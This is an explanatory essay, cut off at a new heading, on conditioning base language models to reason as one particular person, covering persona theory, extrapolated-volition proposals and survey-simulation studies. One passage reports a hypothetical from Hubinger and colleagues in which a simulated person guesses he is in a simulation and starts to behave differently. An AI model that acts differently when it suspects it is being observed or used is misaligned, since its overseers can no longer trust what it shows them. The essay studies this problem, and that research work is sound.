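# Steering base language models to reason as a particular person

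## Why a base model can imitate a person, and why anyone would want it to deliberate as one

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text, given the text so far. Developers first train the network on an enormous collection of documents, most written by people. They adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. A network trained only in this way is a base model. To generate text, a user supplies the opening of a document, and a program draws a fragment according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process. Given the first pages of an interview with a retired judge, a base model continues the interview, and the lines under the judge's name read like something a judge might say.

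Steering a base model to reason as a particular person, the target person, means choosing the opening text so that the model's continuation reasons as that person would. This is conditioning, which changes only the text before the output and leaves the model's weights alone. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, for instance on the target person's collected writings. Using conditioning for this purpose is recent, but writers on AI have wanted for more than twenty years to find out what people would conclude after far more thought than a life allows.

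### How prediction comes to involve people

A base model learns to imitate people because people wrote the documents it was trained on. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a network cannot reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 unless something inside it multiplies. Similarly, continuing a story requires representing what its characters think and want. In one example, which the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a post that David secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what Linda believes and what David is after. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum also requires representing the speakers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who write for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, use the word "persona" for a character that a model has learned to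 simulate in this way. A persona in this sense is the speaker that the output implies, who may not resemble the target person.

The argument shows that training pushes a network to model people, but not that it models them well. An accurate model of Obama improves the network's predictions a lot because there is so much text by him, while an accurate model of someone who appears in two local newspaper stories improves them almost not at all. A persona also can't be more capable than the network that produces it. Marks and colleagues point out that if a character in a story says water boils at 50°C, the author may have planned the mistake or may not have known better. Similarly, a mistake in simulated reasoning may be the target person's or the model's, and it's often impossible to tell which from the text alone.

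### What assistant tuning changes

The public versions of ChatGPT and Claude are assistant-tuned models. Their developers took a base model and trained it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing the replies they judged helpful and accurate and discouraging the others. Conditioning a base model on a prompt can produce some of the same behavior without this training. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations, each with a helpful Assistant, before the user's request and let the model continue the pattern.

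*The Persona Selection Model* proposes that the further training refines this one character and makes it the default. The most telling evidence is a direction that Lu and colleagues (2025) found in the internal activity of assistant-tuned models, which tracks how Assistant-like the current speaker is. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appeared to represent helpful, professional human characters. Emotional conversations could move a tuned model away from the Assistant end of this direction. If the hypothesis is right, the other characters remain after tuning, which mostly changes which character appears. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. Their evidence also concerns the Assistant and broad character types such as villains, so it does not measure how closely a model can imitate one actual person.

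Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, draw a blunt practical conclusion. Most researchers who simulate human speakers prompt an assistant-tuned model to play a role, and the team, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that they should use base models instead. Their case rests on a formula:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

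Here $u$ is the next utterance, $c$ is the context (the document so far), and $z$ is the unseen author, including the author's beliefs, goals and mood at that moment. The term $p(z \mid c)$ is the probability that a given author wrote the text so far, and $p(u \mid c, z)$ is the probability that this author would say $u$ next. The formula multiplies these two probabilities for each author, and the integral adds up the products to give the probability of seeing $u$ next. Sampling from the formula means picking an author who fits the context, then drawing what that author would say.

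The formula describes human text, not the network, so it doesn't imply that the network computes an integral. Training pushes the model's probabilities toward those of its training documents, and Kang and colleagues argue that with enough representative data, the two would nearly match. The requirement that the data be representative matters, because people who write a lot online have more weight in it than people who don't.

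In these terms, assistant tuning interferes with $p(z \mid c)$. Developers want one consistent voice whatever the user types, so the personality in $z$ comes to depend little on the context, which determines little more than the speaker's goals. In a base model, personality still depends on the context, so the right text can "bind" the model to a speaker. The team's experiments on seven pairs of models broadly support this difference.

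This is in slight tension with the persona selection model, according to which a tuned model can still play other characters. Perhaps both are true, and a tuned model that plays the retired judge produces the Assistant's impression of one.

### How much text it takes to pick out one author

Bayes' rule gives a rough feel for the quantities. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose only two authors are in play, the target person and a generic author of the same kind of document, and the prior odds of the target against the generic author are 1 to 1,000. Suppose each sentence in the prompt is twice as probable coming from the target, and that the sentences count as independent evidence. Then each sentence doubles the odds, and after $n$ sentences

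$$\frac{p(\text{target} \mid c)}{p(\text{generic} \mid c)} = \frac{1}{1000} \times 2^{n}.$$

Ten sentences multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes them about even, so the mixture draws roughly half its utterances from each author. After twenty sentences the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in the target's favour, and the mixture almost never draws from the generic author.

The invented numbers make the method look more effective than it is. Sentences from the same page tend to provide overlapping evidence, and the model usually has to distinguish the target from someone of the same profession and generation with similar opinions, rather than from a generic author. If each sentence favours the target over that similar person by only 1.1 to 1, shifting the odds a thousandfold takes 73 sentences instead of 10.

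More evidence of identity changes only $p(z \mid c)$, the distribution over who is speaking. If the network has a poor model of how that person thinks, $p(u \mid c, z)$ will be wrong even when the prompt has identified them correctly. A prompt can help with this only if it contains the person's reasoning as well as their identity.

### Goals defined by what people would conclude

The reason to have a model work through a whole deliberation as a particular person is that any goal a programmer writes down for a powerful AI system may leave out something important. One response is to define the goal indirectly, as whatever people would want after thinking about it properly.

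*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea of volition to humanity. It is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be and had grown up longer together, so far as those wishes converge.

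The clause about thinking faster covers the case where Fred would have found a simpler plan with another week to think. The clause about being closer to the person he would like to be covers the case where Fred has decided to kill Steve and believes he has a principled reason, but would be horrified at the decision once his hatred of Steve had faded. The clause about growing up together is included because people develop their views in company, which an extrapolation of someone thinking alone in a padded cell would leave out.

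Yudkowsky also named three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability about where the same starting person might end up. Muddle is self-contradiction. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and it ranges from conclusions they would accept at once to ones they would find incomprehensible. Greater distance and spread call for more caution, especially before the system acts on a positive wish rather than just a warning. The procedure would start from a readout of the person's brain or an approximate model of their mind, and then do what Yudkowsky calls "something complicated".

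Christiano (2012), in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity*, tried to make a goal of this sort precise. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying values through a process that would discover them. As the blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, the proposal defines the goal as whatever utility function (a scoring of outcomes) a mathematical model of one human brain would come up with after spending centuries in a specified environment reflecting on what is good. This defines a particular utility function even if nobody can compute it, much as "the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$" defines a particular number. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal to avoid obviously terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

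In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), a discussion of the proposal on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter imagined spending the rest of a life in a box with a single moral question. Such a prisoner might grow resentful or fall ill, and might answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that the environment would hold unlimited computing power, so the person could build pleasant surroundings and a community to work with, but granted that the person's values might change in other ways. For example, anyone in such a place would soon realise that they were hypothetical, and might then think differently about the moral importance of hypothetical people. The commenter then objected that a person who builds a world from scratch makes early choices that shape all the later ones, so the whole process might be chaotic. These worries apply just as well to a long deliberation that exists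 only as text as to one carried out by a brain model.

### Language models as the deliberators

In Christiano's proposal the brain model was a mathematical posit. Language models offer something much cruder that already runs.

Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, wanted to use language models to simulate deliberation on questions where informed people disagree, such as how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about abortion. The proposal builds on the mini-public, a small random sample of citizens who study an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. Leike, then at OpenAI, estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, far too much for the millions of small value judgements that go into training an AI system. He estimated that a language model of early 2023 could simulate dozens of hours of deliberation for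 a dollar.

Under the plan, researchers first collect contested questions. They pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record everything. They then fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shaped that participant's views. For a new question, they run several copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them debate, and combine the results. The method is fine-tuning followed by conditioning on the background text, which specifies whom the model should imitate. Leike rejected demographic labels for this purpose because opinions vary so much within any demographic group.

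Leike considered three ways to measure how good the imitation is. The usual training loss is easy to compute, but it mostly tracks word choice, which hardly matters here. The participants themselves could rate how well the model represents their values and their way of deliberating. Researchers could also check whether the simulated group reaches the same decision as a real one. This check comes closest to the purpose but is the most expensive, and it works only if the backgrounds belong to real people who could hold the discussion.

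Leike presented the scheme as a concrete step toward coherent extrapolated volition, but had a large reservation. The full idea would need simulated people who revise their views as they learn about a topic, which Leike thought was technically hard to achieve. The fallback was to wait until living people had changed their values and then record them again, which limits moral progress to human speed. It was also unclear how to improve a simulated person's deliberation without changing their values, since education and practice in critical thinking tend to change what people care about.

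*Do What I Would Have Wanted You to Do* (Trott, 2024) proposes turning a very good language model into a goal-directed system by prompting alone. Its goal would be to do what a particular person, as they were before superintelligent AI existed, would have wanted after careful thought. Trott assumed a learning algorithm far better than existing ones. One commenter observed that Trott had reinvented Yudkowsky's idea for a single person.

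Another commenter objected that a base model will produce the text most likely to follow the prompt, rather than do what X would have wanted. If a document opens with the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", the text that follows on the real internet is fiction about an imaginary factory, and a better model is only more certain to produce fiction. Trott answered that one could equally describe human beings as clumps of molecules obeying physics, and that talk of goals is a charitable reading in both cases. The commenter rejected the parallel because an exact simulation of the molecules in a man picking an apple still shows a man picking an apple, whereas an exact prediction of internet text after that title contains no real factory notes. On this view, prompting works well for material like the proof that there are infinitely many primes, which many people have written out correctly, but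 fails for the blueprint of a working fusion power plant, because nobody had written one.

The objection is sound, and it affects how to set up a simulated deliberation. A document that reports what X concluded after a thousand years of reflection has the same problem as the fusion blueprints, because every such text in the training data is made up. Documents in which X works through an ordinary problem are much more common, so deliberation in small steps is more likely to work than a request for the final verdict. The advantage shrinks as the steps accumulate, though, because no record exists of one person reasoning for centuries.

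Participants in the same thread also disagreed about whether there is a right answer to simulate. One listed many earlier criticisms, including that a person's mood on hearing an argument can decide whether they come to trust it, so the same person might reach quite different conclusions on different days. Another guessed that extrapolation would be fairly stable for modest improvements, such as someone twice as clever thinking for ten times as long, even if it had no single limit. A third agreed that people's values depend on the path they take but thought many of the possible outcomes would still be very good. If the real person's conclusions would vary, a faithful simulation's conclusions should also vary across repeated runs, and perfect agreement between runs would be evidence that the simulation is unfaithful.

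### What this use demands of an imitation

Simulated reflection of this kind has to model a particular person, because the conclusions of someone else with the same age and politics can't be treated as that person's own. It also has to reproduce faithfully how the person reasons. A model that matches a person's known opinions can still be wrong about questions the person has never considered, and those are the questions that would justify running a simulation.

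The persona should also remain stable over a long deliberation, while still changing its opinions when the target person would have, and only then. A simulated person who never gives way to a good argument is a poor deliberator. The difficulty is telling such a change of mind from persona drift, a gradual change that the target person would not have undergone.

Most research on simulated people had a less demanding aim, and studies often blur three targets: a type of person, an invented individual and a real individual. A prompt that describes a conservative woman of sixty from Ohio specifies a type, so many authors keep appreciable weight in the mixture formula. Kang and colleagues note that two runs from the same short description may therefore give the speaker incompatible traits, and that this is not a model error, because each run has drawn a different author. The remedy is to add each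 new trait to the context before the next question, or to start from a life story long enough to settle most of them.

Giving a base model a long life story narrows the range of people it might imitate to something close to one person. If the story is invented, researchers can check whether that person is consistent and plausible, but not whether the answers are correct, because nobody exists to give the correct ones. If the story is about a real person, researchers can ask that person the same questions and compare the answers.

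A model that simulates a type of person well may still predict individuals poorly. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 favour a policy and 40 oppose it, and a model simulates them by assigning 60 yeses and 40 noes at random. The simulated poll matches the real one exactly, but on average the model gets only 52 per cent of the individual answers right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), hardly better than tossing a coin for each person.

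Researchers often use four techniques to single out a speaker. Document framing means choosing a kind of text, such as an essay or a court transcript, in which the target person's words would naturally appear. Exemplars are samples of the person's own speech, writing or answers for the model to continue. A backstory is a first-person account of a life, placed before the question so that the model answers as its narrator. An interview transcript records the person's replies to an interviewer, often over an hour or more, and provides both their life history and their manner of speaking.

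## Document framing: the same person described in different kinds of text

Document framing is the easiest of these techniques to apply because it requires no new facts about the target person. The user only chooses what kind of text the known facts should appear in. This choice matters because a document's form conveys information that its sentences leave out. A column of short answers usually comes from a survey that a pollster will read. A letter has an addressee and a date. Someone writing a memoir expects strangers to read it and has room to give reasons.

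*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains the effect by comparing a model's training data to the output of a camera that records whatever people put online and developers then collect. A prompt tells the model that the camera recorded certain words, and the continuation reflects the circumstances most likely to have produced them. The paper calls this an observation conditional. Supplying text doesn't make what it says true. For example, typing "New York Times" at the top of a page is weaker evidence that the newspaper published an article than the article's appearance on the newspaper's own site.

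The model's inferences from the text also depend on how much it has learned about the person. Evan Hubinger gives the example of a prompt reporting that he has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, but he grew up in the Bay Area, so a model with more information might infer that there was an earthquake. A single framing sentence can therefore lead the model to give the person a motive they never had, especially if they appear rarely in the training data.

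Suppose the target person is Ruth Alder, a fictional retired judge, and the question is whether voters should elect judges. Three different documents can begin with the same three facts about her.

| Form | Opening text | Where such text usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Age: 71. State: Ohio. Occupation: judge, retired. Should voters elect judges? Answer: | An opinion poll |
| First-person sketch | I am 71 and live in Ohio, where I was a judge until I retired. On whether voters should elect judges, I think | A memoir, a newspaper column, a forum post |
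| Second-person portrait | You are 71 and live in Ohio, where you were a judge until you retired. Someone asks you whether voters should elect judges. You answer | A role-playing game, a brief for an actor, a chatbot prompt |

The questionnaire makes a one-word answer likely. The sketch invites an argument addressed to readers who may disagree. Someone other than Ruth writes the portrait, so her answer is what that writer would have her say. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) draws a related distinction between answering as a person and answering about one (e.g. "Think of a Hispanic woman"), and hypothesises that the two can call up different narratives. None of Ruth's three documents gives a year, so the model could place her in 1990 or in 2020.

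### From first-person sketches to three standard formats

The first-person sketch goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020. For each participant in several American surveys, the researchers filled in a template with details such as ideology, party, race, sex and age. One sketch begins, "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican."

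The end of each sketch determined the kind of answer GPT-3 gave. When the researchers wanted four words describing Democrats, they ended the sketch by introducing a list of four words, and GPT-3 nearly always supplied the list. To predict a vote, they ended the sketch with "In 2016, I voted for" and compared the probabilities of the two candidates' names. In another study they replaced the sketch with an interview containing a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions, and GPT-3 predicted the answer to the twelfth. The interview form was practical because it led the model to choose from the options the interviewer had listed.

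The predicted vote matched the participant's reported vote in 85 per cent of cases for 2012, 87 per cent for 2016 and 89 per cent for 2020. In all three years, the figure was 97 per cent for strong partisans but between 53 and 62 per cent, little better than chance, for people who leaned toward neither party. The sketch stated the participant's party, so the model could have made most of its correct predictions from party alone. Argyle and colleagues were studying the opinions of groups, and they warned that their results did not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

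Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared three ways of telling a model which group to imitate. QA gives the group as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question. BIO gives it as a free-text reply to a biographical question, much as Argyle and colleagues had done. PORTRAY instructs the model to pretend to be a member of the group. Later researchers kept the names but altered the formats slightly, making Bio a short first-person biography and Portray the same biography in the second person ("You are a Republican"). The three formats appear in the table above as the questionnaire, the sketch and the portrait.

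The team scored each model by the Wasserstein distance between its answers and the group's, which takes the order of the answers into account. Suppose a question has four options running from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in the group picks "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on the next option is one step away, while a model that puts it all on "not at all" is three steps away. Dividing by the largest possible distance and subtracting from one gives alignment scores of 0.67 and 0. The score for steering toward a group $G$ is then

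$$S_G = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\ \max_{f}\ A\big(D_{\text{model}}(q; f),\, D_G(q)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $f$ is one of the three formats, $D$ is a distribution of answers and $A$ is the alignment score for one question.

They tested nine models, some base and some assistant-tuned, on 500 contentious questions and 22 American demographic groups. Steering brought most models slightly closer to the group they were imitating, but models that matched some groups better than others before steering still did so afterwards. The formula hides any difference between the three formats because it keeps only the best one for each question. It also chooses that format by comparing each one with the human answers, which someone predicting an unknown opinion wouldn't have.

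### Changing the form while keeping the facts

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested the three formats on base models and report the results separately. They reran part of a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Each format gave the model the same kinds of demographic facts, including age, gender, race, education, income and party. They wanted to reproduce the answers of each party's supporters as a group, so they did not test whether a model could imitate an individual supporter.

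The main measure, the hostility gap, is the average difference between the two parties' ratings of the same party. For example, it compares how Democrats rate Democrats with how Republicans rate Democrats. Among the human respondents the gap was 1.63 for Democrats and 1.61 for Republicans. The base models gave these gaps for Democrats:

| Base model | Questionnaire | First-person sketch | Second-person portrait |
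|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

On Mistral-Small, the portrait produced a gap about nine times as large as the questionnaire did. The questionnaire did worst on all five models for Republicans and on four of the five for Democrats. The exception was Mixtral, where the questionnaire came closest to the human figure for Democrats but still produced only 42 per cent of the human gap. Life stories placed before the same survey came closer to the human figure than any of the short formats on every model.

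The questionnaire may have done poorly because it makes party one field among several, with nothing to suggest that the speaker cares about it. But that should apply to Mixtral too, and there the questionnaire gave the most accurate gap for Democrats. Mixtral's result also depends on the measure, since the portrait gave a more accurate overall distribution of answers, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.11 against the questionnaire's 0.13.

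The order of the formats changes again on two other surveys that Kang, Moon and colleagues reran. In one, partisans said how willing each party would be to subvert democracy for its own benefit. The human gap for Republicans was 0.40, and Qwen2-72B gave 0.37 with the first-person sketch but 0.13 with the portrait, which contained the same facts. In the other, people guessed how the opposing party had rated the two parties, and the survey compared their guesses with the actual ratings. The human gap for Republicans was 1.18, and Qwen2.5-72B gave 4.50 with the questionnaire, 0.73 with the sketch and 3.03 with the portrait. On Llama-3.1-70B, all three formats produced a gap in the wrong direction.

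These results show that format can change a base model's answers a great deal, but they don't support a general ranking of the formats. The questionnaire looks like a poor default for questions about party hostility, but otherwise the best format depends on the model and the question. Anyone simulating a target person would do better to test several formats on questions the person has already answered than to adopt the one that did best in another study.

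The comparison also can't show which feature of a format matters, because the questionnaire differs from the sketch in several ways at once. Longer documents make this problem worse. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) gave models 65 survey answers from each of 522 real people, either as a list of questions and answers or as a life story. GPT-4o, an assistant-tuned model, wrote the stories, and any motive or turning point it added to connect the answers is a new claim about a real person.

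### Telling the model what year it is

A document's date is also part of its frame. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests how the date affects behaviour, using a method called temporal grounding. Before the experiment begins, an interviewer in the text asks what year it is, and the researchers write the speaker's answer themselves, so that the model continues a conversation set in, say, 2014.

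They used it to rerun four experiments on Americans' favouritism toward their own party. Two used the Dictator Game, in which a player receives 10 dollars and decides how much to give to a stranger. The other two used the Trust Game, in which the amount sent is tripled and the stranger may return some of it. Players knew the stranger's party. Favouritism means how much more they gave to someone from their own party than to someone from the other.

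The team had base models write long life stories in answer to interview questions, then matched each real participant to the invented narrator with the most similar demographics. The model played the game as that narrator. The researchers also used what they call consistency filtering, which repeats the narrator's identity and party during the simulation and removes implausible responses. These are the results for Mistral-Small, a base model, with each method added separately and with both together. The figures are in dollars, except in the 2015 Trust Game, where players divided ten raffle tickets.

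| Experiment | Neither | Year only | Filtering only | Both | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator Game, 2014 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Dictator Game, 2019 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| Trust Game, 2015 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Trust Game, 2019 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.39 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

Moon and colleagues write that adding the year or filtering, each used alone, improved the match with human results in the Dictator Game. Their 2014 figures contradict this, because adding only the year moved the result further from the human one. Adding only the year also made the match slightly worse in the 2019 Trust Game. When filtering was already in use, adding the year improved the match in all four experiments. Perhaps a date helps only when the text repeatedly indicates who is speaking, but four comparisons on a single model are too few to settle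 that.

The short formats did less well than life stories in these games, even when both methods were used. In the 2014 Dictator Game, Democrats favoured their own party by about 0.66 dollars. On Mixtral, the questionnaire gave 0.26, which was too low, and the first-person sketch gave 1.04, which was too high. Life stories gave 0.70. Life stories were not the most accurate in every comparison, but they were the most consistent across games and models.

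The same study shows how much the wording of the task matters. Human participants showed far more favouritism in the Dictator Game in 2019 than in 2014, and the researchers who ran the 2019 experiment suspected that the country had become more partisan. But they had also rewritten the instructions and recruited different people. Moon and colleagues simulated all eight combinations of year, instructions and participants. With the 2014 instructions and participants, changing only the year raised simulated favouritism from 0.72 to 1.12 dollars. Changing only the instructions raised it to 1.77. On average across the combinations, changing the instructions added 1.18 dollars and changing the year added 0.40, while changing the participants made almost no difference.

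The older instructions told players that the more money they obtained, the more successful they would be. The newer ones ended by asking how much to send to the "REPUBLICAN" or "DEMOCRAT". Moon and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to what they have read most recently. They may be right, but six of the eight combinations have no human results to check against. A base model may also react more strongly than a person would to the last line of a prompt, which would make the simulation exaggerate the effect of the wording.

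The year given in a prompt determines which stage of the target person's life the model simulates. Ruth Alder may have held different views on sentencing as a new judge than in retirement, and without a date the model can mix them. The wording of questions needs as much care. In a simulated deliberation, the speaker answers hundreds of questions, and the effect of slanted wording could be mistaken for the person's own opinion.

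### When the likeliest author is someone else

Temporal grounding relies on the many documents that people wrote in 2014 and 2019. Moon and colleagues would not expect it to work as well for 1950, and no documents exist from 3026. This limit is related to the main objection to document framing, which commenters raised under *Do What I Would Have Wanted You to Do*: an impressive title usually leads the model to write fiction.

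A page headed "Ruth Alder's conclusions after a thousand years of reflection" most likely comes from a novelist, a satirist or perhaps an admirer, so the model predicts what such a writer would have Ruth conclude. In the mixture formula, the heading moves probability away from Ruth and toward people who write about characters like her. The commenter who pressed the point added that if a base model did produce something nobody can yet write, it would be predicting badly.

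Hubinger and colleagues gave a small demonstration with text-davinci-003, an assistant-tuned version of GPT-3.5. When they supplied the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research group, and added the heading "Introduction", the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and outlined its contents. The new frame changed the kind of document, but, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, it only elicited an article that claims to solve the problem. They could not tell whether this was the best the model could do. They report their first attempt with each prompt.

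Setting a document in the future seems to cause the same trouble. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to write as someone living in the present, even when told otherwise. When they asked a related model, text-davinci-002, whether newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its answers were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The team tentatively concluded that the model treats text about the future as fiction.

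One proposed remedy is to supply more evidence that the document is genuine, such as news coverage or endorsements from experts. Another is to attach the true date and web address to every training document, so that a user can later specify a reliable site and a future date. Developers could also train a model on documents in chronological order, which would make predicting later text from earlier text its normal task.

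These remedies might produce a sincere forecast of what people will publish in 2050. They don't help with a thousand years of reflection, because an accurate forecast would not have Ruth living that long. Adding evidence for something so unlikely can also backfire. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players were probably human, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a brilliant thousand-year deliberation under Ruth's name might lead the model to predict an AI system writing as Ruth.

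The best reply to the objection is to choose documents that the target person could plausibly have written. A document causes trouble when its most likely author is someone else. The problem can't simply be that the document is invented, since everything a simulation produces is text the person never wrote. Retired judges do write letters to colleagues, and some keep notebooks. The training data contains many genuine texts like a notebook entry from a particular day in 2019 in which Ruth considers one objection to electing judges. The next entry can take up her answer. She then reaches her conclusion in the course of writing, so it doesn't have to be stated in a heading beforehand.

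In a notebook, the model also writes out some of the thinking that a heading only implies has happened. If a prompt jumps from a question to the answer a year later, the model has to infer the result of that year's thinking without writing any of it down. When the steps are written out, later entries can build on them and a reader can check them.

Ordinary documents also help keep the simulated person from suspecting that he is in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that makes its decisions by simulating interviews with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might work out from the questions that his answers are being used to run a company, conclude that he is in a simulation, and start to behave differently. Hubinger and colleagues recommend situations that would not make a real person suspicious. For example, a letter from a former colleague would arouse less suspicion than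 an invitation to determine the future of humanity.

This reply weakens as the notebook grows, because the model has written more and more of it. Hubinger and colleagues had text-davinci-002 write an article on the future of AI, and it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". When they put the byline under the title instead, the model filled in the name Sophia. The model was assistant-tuned, which may have made it more likely to mention AI, but a base model could draw the same inference from a long stretch of machine-written prose. Each new entry in Ruth's notebook is evidence about who wrote it, and if the entries read like a machine's work, Ruth is no longer the most likely author. Including text that Ruth really wrote would add evidence that she is the author.

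## Samples of a person's own words: the Berkeley comparison of base and assistant-tuned models

Samples of Ruth Alder's own writing, called exemplars, would give a model information about her that a description leaves out. A description can include the fact that she is blunt, but three of her letters would also show what she is blunt about, which objections she bothers to answer and where she stops arguing.

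A base model needs no instruction to imitate samples of a person's words. If a transcript contains four remarks labelled "Ruth" and ends with her name and a colon, the most likely next remark is one that the speaker of the first four would make, because the same name usually marks the same speaker. In terms of the mixture formula, each remark is evidence of who is speaking, and it also shows some of her reasoning.

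Kang and colleagues claim that short samples of dialogue are enough to bind a base model to a specific person. The same group had previously done this with long life stories. Their experiments give good evidence that base models write more like people than assistant-tuned models do, but much weaker evidence that a base model writes like one particular person.

### Predicting someone's next message

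The team took real conversations, cut each one off just before a human speaker's turn, and had models write the missing turn. They used seven pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its tuned version. The models had 7 to 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The conversations came from five collections. One contains Reddit threads, and two others, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, contain people's conversations with chatbots. In MultiWOZ, people ask for help with tasks such as booking restaurants in Cambridge, and in DialOp, one person plans a day out with another's help. Together the collections gave 4,185 cut-off points, and each model wrote eight continuations from every point.

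For a Reddit thread, the base model received the title and the comments, each under its author's name, followed by the target user's name. The tuned model received the same thread with an instruction to simulate that user. People normally use the two kinds of model this way, but it means the study compares two prompts as well as two sets of weights. The team doesn't describe a run in which a tuned model continued the thread without that instruction.

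One of their measures is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid c) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the reply, $T$ is the number of text fragments in it, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before fragment $t$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments. If a model has learned how people continue a conversation, real replies should be about as surprising to it as its own. These are the results on Reddit:

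| Model | Base, human replies | Base, own replies | Tuned, human replies | Tuned, own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

The tuned Qwen models' own replies were highly predictable to them, and people's replies were not. Tuning changed Mistral much less. In this table the base models' own replies were 1.3 to 1.6 times as surprising as people's, and on WildChat the ratio for Mistral was 2.5, so Kang and colleagues are generous in describing the base models as near parity. Base models apparently tend to produce stranger text than people do. Some of the human replies may also have been in the training data, since the collections are public. That would make human text look easier to predict than it is, though it wouldn't explain why tuning makes it harder to predict.

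Perplexity is calculated fragment by fragment, so to compare whole replies the team used MAUVE, a measure of how similar two bodies of text are. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for replies that have similar meanings. The program then groups the replies into clusters and compares the share of human replies in each cluster with the share of model replies. The score falls if the model leaves out things that people say or adds things that they don't. A score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable by this test.

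| Collection | Mistral-24B base | Mistral-24B tuned | Qwen2.5-14B base | Qwen2.5-14B tuned | Qwen3-14B base | Qwen3-14B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| DialOp | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

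In the main result, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on the first three collections, except that the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.86 on WildChat and 0.82 on LMSYS-Chat. Scores were much lower on MultiWOZ and DialOp, where the speaker is pursuing a goal, and on MultiWOZ the tuned Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher than its base version. DialOp supplied only 306 cut-off points, which may account for part of the drop. Still, the lower scores are probably more relevant, because a simulated deliberation is more like planning a trip than chatting on a forum.

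Base models also gave more varied replies. In the Reddit data, the eight continuations from base Qwen3-14B amounted to about 6.3 distinct replies by the Vendi score, compared with 3.3 for the tuned version. Variety is good when the aim is to represent a population. It's harder to judge for a single person, because each conversation contains only one real reply, which doesn't show how much that person's answers would have varied. If the model gives eight very different answers for Ruth, it might be imitating eight different authors.

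### When a simulated speaker recites a profile

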